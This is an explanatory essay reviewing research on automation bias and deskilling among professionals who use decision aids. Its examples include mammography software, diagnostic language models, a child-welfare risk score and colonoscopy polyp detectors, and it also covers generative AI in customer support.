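AccComp's accountants ran into trouble after they lost their software. Most professionals who use a decision aid, software that suggests an answer but leaves the decision to a person, still have it, and their employers count on them to notice when it is wrong. Breast screening is a good place to test whether they do, because a biopsy or a later scan usually shows the correct answer.

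### Cancers the software left unmarked

Early mammography software marked suspicious areas on X-rays so that the person reading them would take another look. One product, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers in an early evaluation. It also averaged two marks per case, so most of its marks were false alarms. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the software. The software made no significant difference to how many women with cancer they called back for further tests.

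*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers did when the software failed. The earlier trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases. Half were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of those 30, either by leaving the films unmarked or by marking the wrong place. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

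| Cancers in the test | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on an X-ray. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random because they added the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The readers without the software also recalled more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, and slightly more healthy women, so they may have been more cautious in general. Greater caution probably explains only part of the gap, which was widest for the films with no marks.

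The readers with the software didn't seem to realise how badly it was doing. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, when it had missed about twice that share. Five said its marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

They may have looked less carefully at unmarked films, just as the students in the flight simulator looked less carefully when their aid gave no alert. Or they may have seen something odd and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. This second habit is partly reasonable, since a film without marks is probably healthy when the software marks nearly everything.

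The problem has persisted since R2 ImageChecker fell out of use. In an experiment published in July 2026, ten British readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. The same people read the cases both times, so a difference between groups can't explain the fall. But the experiment was small, the AI reading always came second, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

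Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone, and each fixation was about 0.02 seconds shorter. These changes are small compared with the drop of 32 percentage points, so readers may have looked at many of the cancers and then dismissed them. That would fit the second explanation better than the first.

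The AI did help readers dismiss false alarms. They dismissed 39% of the healthy cases it had flagged, up from 21% when they worked alone. On one healthy mammogram, the AI displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Readers who miss more cancers and dismiss more false alarms may simply have become less willing to recall anyone.

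### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists notice when software gives them a wrong answer, which might be easier to notice than a missing mark. They asked 27 radiologists to assign each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from a fake AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

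| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The five most experienced radiologists in the study reported in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) had been practising for more than 15 years on average. When the AI suggested the wrong category, they still chose a wrong one more than half the time. They were right more than twice as often as the beginners in these cases, but the groups barely differed when the AI's suggestion was right. This suggests that resisting bad advice depends partly on skill, although five people are too few to say how much.

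The fall from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong advice, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. A beginner who would have got 60% right alone might rise to 80% with good advice and fall to 20% with bad advice, so the bad advice would lower her score by 40 points, not 60. The test also counted only the exact category as correct, though a near miss wouldn't always have changed a patient's treatment.

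*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify.

Language models can make verification especially hard, because they may give a full diagnosis with a plausible argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested whether AI-trained doctors would still accept such a diagnosis when it was wrong. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released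 in 2024. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases.

Doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time. Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% and were right 90.5% of the time. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the drop in scores on the cases with errors was about twice as large as the averages show.

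Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted it. The trial shows that doctors who had taken the course could still be misled by wrong AI advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Both groups also had AI advice, so some of the gap between them may come from good advice improving the comparison group's results.

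*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 follow-up trial of a different safeguard, in which 72 doctors with AI training used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors saw the model's usual accuracy on benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

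Three other language models rated each case. The traffic light therefore alerted the doctors to some of the errors, and the trial doesn't show that they became better at spotting errors themselves. Hospitals might reasonably not care, as long as patients get the right diagnosis. But the warning works only if the other models don't make the same mistake, and they are probably better at spotting errors planted by researchers than errors that all language models tend to make.

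Doctors also follow bad advice from people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much harm whether doctors thought it came from a human expert or an AI. But a hospital's software may give the same wrong advice to all its doctors, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the few who consult her.

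These experiments used far more errors than a doctor would normally meet, and no patient's health depended on the answers. One older study examined cases from real practice in which software that reads heart traces had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. That implies clinicians caught about 75% of the errors, a much higher share than Dratsch's radiologists caught. Clinicians can read a heart trace themselves, and they usually know something else about the patient.

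### A hotline where staff overrode the wrong scores

The best evidence that staff can correct a faulty system in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that searched official records and scored each report from 1 to 20. A high score meant the child was likely to end up in care or be reported again. If the score for risk of care was 18 or more, a worker needed her supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

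A fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Most of these errors were small, but some were large. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared the workers' decisions with the displayed and corrected scores.

The workers did take the tool into account. Among reports that warranted the highest-risk flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before they had the tool to 71% afterwards. But they also often investigated reports whose displayed score was too low. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

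The workers seem to have chosen well which families to investigate. In that range, more than half of the families they investigated whose risk had been scored too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated. Even when the displayed risk of care was more than 12 points too low, workers were about as likely to investigate a high-risk report as when the tool had flagged it.

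Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports flagged as highest risk and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Below the top range of scores, they showed little sign of noticing overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons why oversight worked as well as it did. The workers had information from outside the tool, because they had heard the call and could look up the official records themselves. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They were also free to disagree with it, although the most serious cases needed a supervisor's approval. The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

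Hotline workers did well on the cases their tool had underrated, while radiologists did badly on the cancers their software had left unmarked. Independent information was probably an important reason for the difference. A radiologist studies the same image as her software, and a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. The fault in the hotline's tool had little to do with how hard a case was, so a family could look obviously at risk to the worker and still get a low score.

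The workers may not have recognized many of the errors as errors. A worker who had already decided from the call and the records that a child was in danger would have ordered an investigation whatever the score was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind its scores, which implies that they hadn't detected it, even though they corrected many of the results. We also don't know whether people hired after the tool arrived, who had never had to judge a case without a score, would have done as well.

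Some of a decision aid's errors are almost impossible to detect one case at a time. The Epic Sepsis Model warns doctors that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who gets a false alert can't tell from that patient how often the model is wrong, and if the model gives no alert, she may never learn that it should have.

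Hospitals have to find such failures by adding up results across patients. Counting how often doctors override the software is not enough because, as Sánchez points out, an override rate near zero could mean either that doctors have stopped thinking about the advice or that the advice is good. To know what share of the software's errors doctors catch, a hospital also has to find the errors they accepted.

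### More cancers found with less reading

The strongest evidence for decision aids is the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 participants in Sweden's breast-screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest.

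| MASAI results, as Sánchez reports them | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 participants | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy participants correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arm found 29% more cancers, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because screening can find some that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure how many of the extra cancers were harmless, or how many women died from breast cancer. It did measure interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds and include some that radiologists overlooked. These were no more common with AI by the trial's standard, and the slightly lower rate in the AI arm could be due to chance.

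MASAI's results are compatible with those of the eye-tracking experiment. Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and a radiologist working alone finds 75% of the cancers. With software that marks 80 of the cancers and misses 20, she finds 90% of the marked ones (72) but only 40% of the others (8). Alone she would have found 15 of those 20, but her total still rises from 75 to 80.

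With the same percentages, she would do worse with the software than without it if it missed more than 30 of the 100 cancers. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers in the set Alberdi and colleagues assembled, so their readers' poor performance is unsurprising.

MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme and had no arm in which AI worked alone, so we can't work out from it how much the radiologists added.

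### When a person improves on the machine

To find out what a person adds to an AI's work, researchers have to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that did this, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did much better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

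This average combines two opposite results. The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were initially better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis shows the contrast clearly because it used similar participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
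|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, a professional who loses skill may also become worse at recognising when to overrule the AI. But they compared different people and tasks, and didn't follow anyone as their skill declined.

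A checker can also do harm by overruling right answers, and as the AI improves, this harm becomes more likely to outweigh the benefit of correcting errors. For example, a checker might correct 60% of an AI's errors but wrongly change 4% of its right answers. If the AI gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, she corrects 180 errors and introduces 28, so accuracy rises from 70% to 85.2%. If the AI gets 950 right, she corrects 30 errors and introduces 38, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.2%. The second AI gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so to raise its accuracy she would have to correct errors at more than 19 times the rate at which she changes right answers.

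That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. In cancer screening, an unnecessary recall is usually much less serious than a missed tumour, so it may be worth keeping a checker who slightly lowers overall accuracy. Law and ethics may also require a person to decide. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in such cases the gain over people working alone is the more relevant measure.

Most of their data came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, and in these tasks people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In tasks such as writing or making images, the combination seemed to do slightly better than either alone, but with only 34 results this could be chance. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no detectable difference on average. This counts against displaying the system's confidence, one of the safeguards that Dratsch and his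 colleagues proposed. The traffic lights in the 2026 trial may have worked better because other models produced them.

Doctors have since had access to much stronger AI models than those in these experiments, and the early results looked similar. In a randomised trial with 50 American doctors published in 2024, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance, and that the benefit may be larger when doctors have training or a workflow built around collaboration. But Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

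If an AI is reliably better than professionals, an employer could let it decide alone. In a trial with 900 patients, an automated system for detecting diabetic eye disease met its American regulatory targets without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients. A specialist might have caught some of the 12.8% of cases it missed, but might also have overruled some of its correct answers.

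Employers can also divide the work between the person and the AI. In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. The much larger MASAI trial divided the work in a similar way, using AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

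## Whether doctors lose skill when the AI is switched off: the colonoscopy studies, 2021–2026

The experiments on decision aids mostly tested professionals while the software was running. To find out whether months of using AI make professionals worse at working alone, researchers have to test them again with it switched off. They have done this most thoroughly in colonoscopy, where doctors in several hospitals have worked both with and without AI and record what they find.

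In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining as she pulls the camera back out. She looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which are benign growths that can turn into cancer if left in place. The AI analyses the video live and marks anything that looks like a polyp.

### What the adenoma detection rate measures

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in *Endoscopy*, suggests that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. It warns that AI could weaken the link by pointing out tiny adenomas that were already in view, which would raise the rate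 without making the inspection more thorough.

The detection rate is a share of all patients, including those who have no adenomas. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have an adenoma, and an endoscopist finds one in 28 of them. Her detection rate is 28%, but she has found an adenoma in 70% of the patients who have one. If only 32 of her next 100 patients have an adenoma and she still finds one in 70% of them, her detection rate drops to about 22%, though she is as good as before. A fall in the rate can therefore mean either that the doctor has got worse or that fewer of her patients have adenomas.

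### A fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

Most of the debate is about *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The researchers reviewed past records from four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so whether a doctor had AI depended on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

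Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before they started using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the doctors had started using AI (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

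The trial randomised days rather than doctors, and all 19 doctors used the AI, so the study has no comparison group that worked through the same winter without it. Anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter could have lowered the rate, and Sánchez lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

The supply of patients certainly changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, of which 734 used AI. The doctors weren't necessarily busier, because these figures exclude the screening they had stopped doing. But the people on the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting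 each bowel, so we can't tell whether they had started to rush.

The recorded differences between patients don't explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are rarer in younger people. Across the whole study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger patients. Age alone would produce a six-point fall only if the share of patients aged 60 or over dropped by about 29 percentage points, which is unlikely when the median age fell by only three years. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference would tend to raise the detection rate. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out, because the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had a colonoscopy.

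### Where the fall was largest

The fall varied a great deal between the four centres.

| Polish centre | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate after, with AI off | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12 |
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −4 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −1 |

The centres with the highest initial adenoma detection rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A centre that finds adenomas in 39.7% of patients over three months probably had some luck as well as skill, and the luck is unlikely to last. The researchers also suggest that centres with low rates had less room to get worse.

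Regression to the mean doesn't easily explain the whole result, because on its own it should have raised the rates at the centres where they were low, and those rates fell slightly. But the result depends heavily on Centre 3. Without it, the combined rate at the other three centres fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The fall was also concentrated among the five women in the study, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women had started much higher, so regression to the mean may again explain part of the drop. It is hard to see why women would have come to depend more on the AI. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the detection rate of male endoscopists at a Chinese hospital but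 made no clear difference to that of women.

### Worse with the AI on as well

The Polish doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients on days when they had AI and in 22.4% on AI-free days in the same months, though the difference could be chance. Their rate with AI was lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI.

This is hard to explain if only the doctors' ability to work alone changed, because AI is supposed to raise detection. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* cites an analysis of 21 randomised trials with an average detection rate of 44.0% with AI and 35.9% without, although its own trial, with experienced endoscopists in routine practice, found no significant gain. Even if the AI had not helped the Polish doctors, their rate when they used it should have stayed near 28%.

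Fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate whether the AI was on or off. In that case, the change in patients would explain some or all of the apparent deskilling. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less careful generally, with the AI making up only part of the loss. That would be worse than the study's main result, because patients would have had worse examinations even with the AI on. The fall from 28.4% to 25.3% is small enough to be chance, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

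Budzyń and colleagues also argue that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, earlier trials in which the same doctors alternated between working with and without it exaggerated its benefit. Those trials would have compared AI with an artificially low detection rate. The argument is sound, but it depends on the deskilling being real.

It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, which are large or have other features that make cancer more likely, hardly changed, from 0.062 per procedure before the AI arrived to 0.063 afterwards. The doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards. This is mildly reassuring, but the confidence interval for advanced adenomas includes a rise or fall of 0.03, about half the starting rate.

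### The letters in reply

The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation" in one of them, which has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They think doctors practise part of a task less when a tool reliably takes it over, and turn their attention to other things. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching every frame for polyps and more on exposing the folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this shift is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

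If doctors had shifted their attention to more useful work, some other part of their performance should have improved. The Polish study found no such improvement. Detection of advanced adenomas stayed level, and the study didn't measure how well doctors exposed the bowel or judged what they found. Reallocation therefore remains possible, but the study offers no evidence for it.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, worried that the study might have understated the problem. Its detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer and are harder to see. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues agreed that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions. They also described their study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

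### Before, during and after in Norway

In a Norwegian trial reported in June 2026, 13 endoscopists all did colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The endoscopists worked at three clinics and did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

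The trial counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Norwegian endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The six experienced doctors found polyps about as often in the last phase as in the first (odds ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three found them more often and three less often.

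The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI on, but showed no clear gain once it was off. The odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first, which allows for differences between doctors, was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The group's average rate kept more than half of the gain because three doctors with below-average rates did very few procedures in the last phase (25, 17 and 14). If each of the seven doctors had done the same share of the procedures as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%, slightly below where they started.

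The AI improved these doctors' performance while they used it, but there was no sign that the improvement lasted once it was switched off. Pedersen and colleagues had expected it to last. By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study and might have improved in that time even without AI. Their flat result could therefore hide a small loss from using AI, or a small gain that the study had too few procedures to detect.

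### Whether the two studies disagree

Many readers will take the Norwegian result as a failure to replicate the Polish one, but the studies tested different things.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| When they worked without AI | On some days, while using AI on others | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm |
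| AI tool | ENDO-AID (Olympus), switched on automatically | GI Genius (Medtronic), switched on by the doctor |

The choice of measure could matter a great deal, because if doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook tiny adenomas, only the Polish measure would show it. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits that explanation. The Norwegian measure does include serrated lesions, but doctors estimate polyp size by eye, and their estimates vary.

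The Norwegian trial was also a weak test of whether experienced doctors come to depend on the AI, because the tool didn't raise their detection even when it was on. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced ones may have been less enthusiastic about using it. If they ignored it, they would not have lost skill by relying on it.

Even if we set these differences aside, the two results don't clearly conflict. A rough test compares the natural logarithms of the odds ratios for experienced doctors, which are −0.37 for Poland and −0.07 for Norway, a gap of about 0.30. Dividing the width of each confidence interval, also in logarithms, by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.132 and 0.099. The square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.17, is the standard error of the gap. The gap is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, and if the true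 effects were identical, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The Polish odds ratio is adjusted for patients' characteristics and the Norwegian one isn't, but using the unadjusted Polish figure of 0.70 makes almost no difference.

The two confidence intervals also overlap, between 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who starts at about 28%, that range corresponds to a final rate of roughly 23% to 26%. Both studies are compatible with a real loss of two to five percentage points, and also with a larger loss in Poland than in Norway.

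Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

### Three years in Yokohama

A Japanese hospital helps test this idea because its doctors also kept using AI for some patients and not for others. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed colonoscopies there from 2021 to 2023, after the hospital had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

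Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before they had AI kept improving on patients they examined without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. If using AI on some patients made doctors careless with others, detection without AI should have fallen, so the study is evidence against both the timing explanation and the Polish result.

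*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the evidence reassuring but notes that it comes from a single hospital and that the research team included the AI's developers. The editorial also contrasts the study with the Polish one, saying that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were highly experienced. A more serious problem is that doctors can improve a good deal in three years, so the Japanese doctors might have improved even more without AI.

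The letter in *Endoscopy* reported that, in the same data, doctors working without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger than those working with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually easier to see than small adenomas, and the hospital didn't assign patients to rooms at random, so the patients examined without AI may have been sicker. If so, that may also partly explain the hospital's good detection rate without AI.

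### Where the doctors look

Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. Skill decay in the strict sense comes instead from lack of practice, and the Polish doctors had little time to get out of practice. They had decades of experience, and they did 648 of the later procedures without AI, only 18% fewer than the 795 they had done before. If the fall in detection was real, a lapse of attention is a more plausible cause than a lost ability to recognise adenomas.

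Eye-tracking offers some support. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, with and without AI, and recorded their eye movements. With the AI on, participants' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen, and they more often mistook normal bowel for a polyp. The AI spotted polyps faster than people did, but *Author commentary on Joel Troya et al* (2022) reports that using the AI didn't significantly speed up their reactions. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that endoscopists with AI wait for its marks instead of searching systematically.

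Where doctors look affects what they find. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a trial of 400 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of patients whose colonoscopy used eye-tracking to guide the doctor's gaze, and in 39.2% of those who had an ordinary colonoscopy.

But a shorter eye path isn't always a worse search. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* found that slow eye movements were associated with finding more adenomas, and estimated that a doctor may fail to recognise a growth unless her gaze rests on it for at least a tenth of a second. Eyes that jump around less also travel a shorter path. The extra mistakes in Troya's experiment suggest that the AI did some harm, but they were false alarms, whereas the Polish doctors found too few adenomas.

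Most importantly, Troya and colleagues recorded people's eye movements while the AI was on. The explanation of the Polish result requires the same habits to persist after it is switched off, and nobody has shown that they do. Researchers have begun to study real procedures. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* lists a completed study that used eye-tracking glasses during colonoscopies on 52 patients. To test the explanation, researchers would need to record the same doctors working without AI, both before they first use it and after months of using it. They would also need a comparison group of doctors who never used it, to rule out changes in the patients or the season.

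### Doctors who learn with AI

These studies don't show what happens to doctors who have used AI from the start, because even the least experienced Norwegians had done 100 colonoscopies before the trial. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI raised detection while it was on. The paper's priority for future research is how using AI affects trainees' later performance without it.

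In an early Polish study of this question, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at how six endoscopists performed once they were working independently. They report that training with AI led to better colonoscopies later. That is the opposite of never-skilling, but with only six people, the difference could easily be due to who happened to train with the AI.

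## What generative AI does to learning, 2023–2026

The software in the colonoscopy studies marks polyps but doesn't explain how to find them. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, can show a beginner how an expert would handle a problem, so it might teach people as well as help them.

### Support agents and the outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides the best evidence that working with AI can leave people more skilled. The study covered 5,172 agents who gave technical support by online chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small-business owners in the United States. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

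A supplier trained one of OpenAI's GPT models on the company's past chats, with information on which had gone well and which came from top agents. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. If it had too little data on a problem, it suggested nothing. The agent could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

The company introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people could train agents to use it, so some agents got it months before others. This let the researchers compare agents who had the tool with those still waiting for it. Agents resolved an average of 2.0 problems an hour before they had the tool and 2.5 afterwards, a rise of 25%. Some of that rise would have happened anyway as they gained experience. After allowing for this and other changes over time, the researchers estimated that the tool itself raised the rate by 15%.

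The less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, resolving about 30% more problems an hour. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. The best agents got only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. The researchers think the tool passed on the best agents' habits to the rest, and they found some evidence that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones.

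All of these results measure assisted performance. But the tool sometimes stopped working, and when agents had to answer customers alone, they were still more productive than before they first had it. This is upskilling in the personal sense, measured in ordinary work. The gain was larger for agents who had used the tool longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions closely.

NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during outages, agents who had used the AI system outperformed those who never had. This alone would be weak evidence that they learned from it, because they were already better before they got it (they solved 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got it). Comparing agents with their own earlier record avoids this problem, but some of their improvement may have come from practice.

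Suppose a support agent resolves 2.0 problems an hour before she has the tool, and 2.3 during an outage of the tool six months later. If a similar colleague without the tool has gone from 2.0 to 2.2 in that time, the agent has probably learned something from using it. If the colleague has reached 2.4, the tool has slowed the agent's learning, even though she improved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each agent's months in the job in their preferred calculations, which should account for most of the improvement that comes from experience alone.

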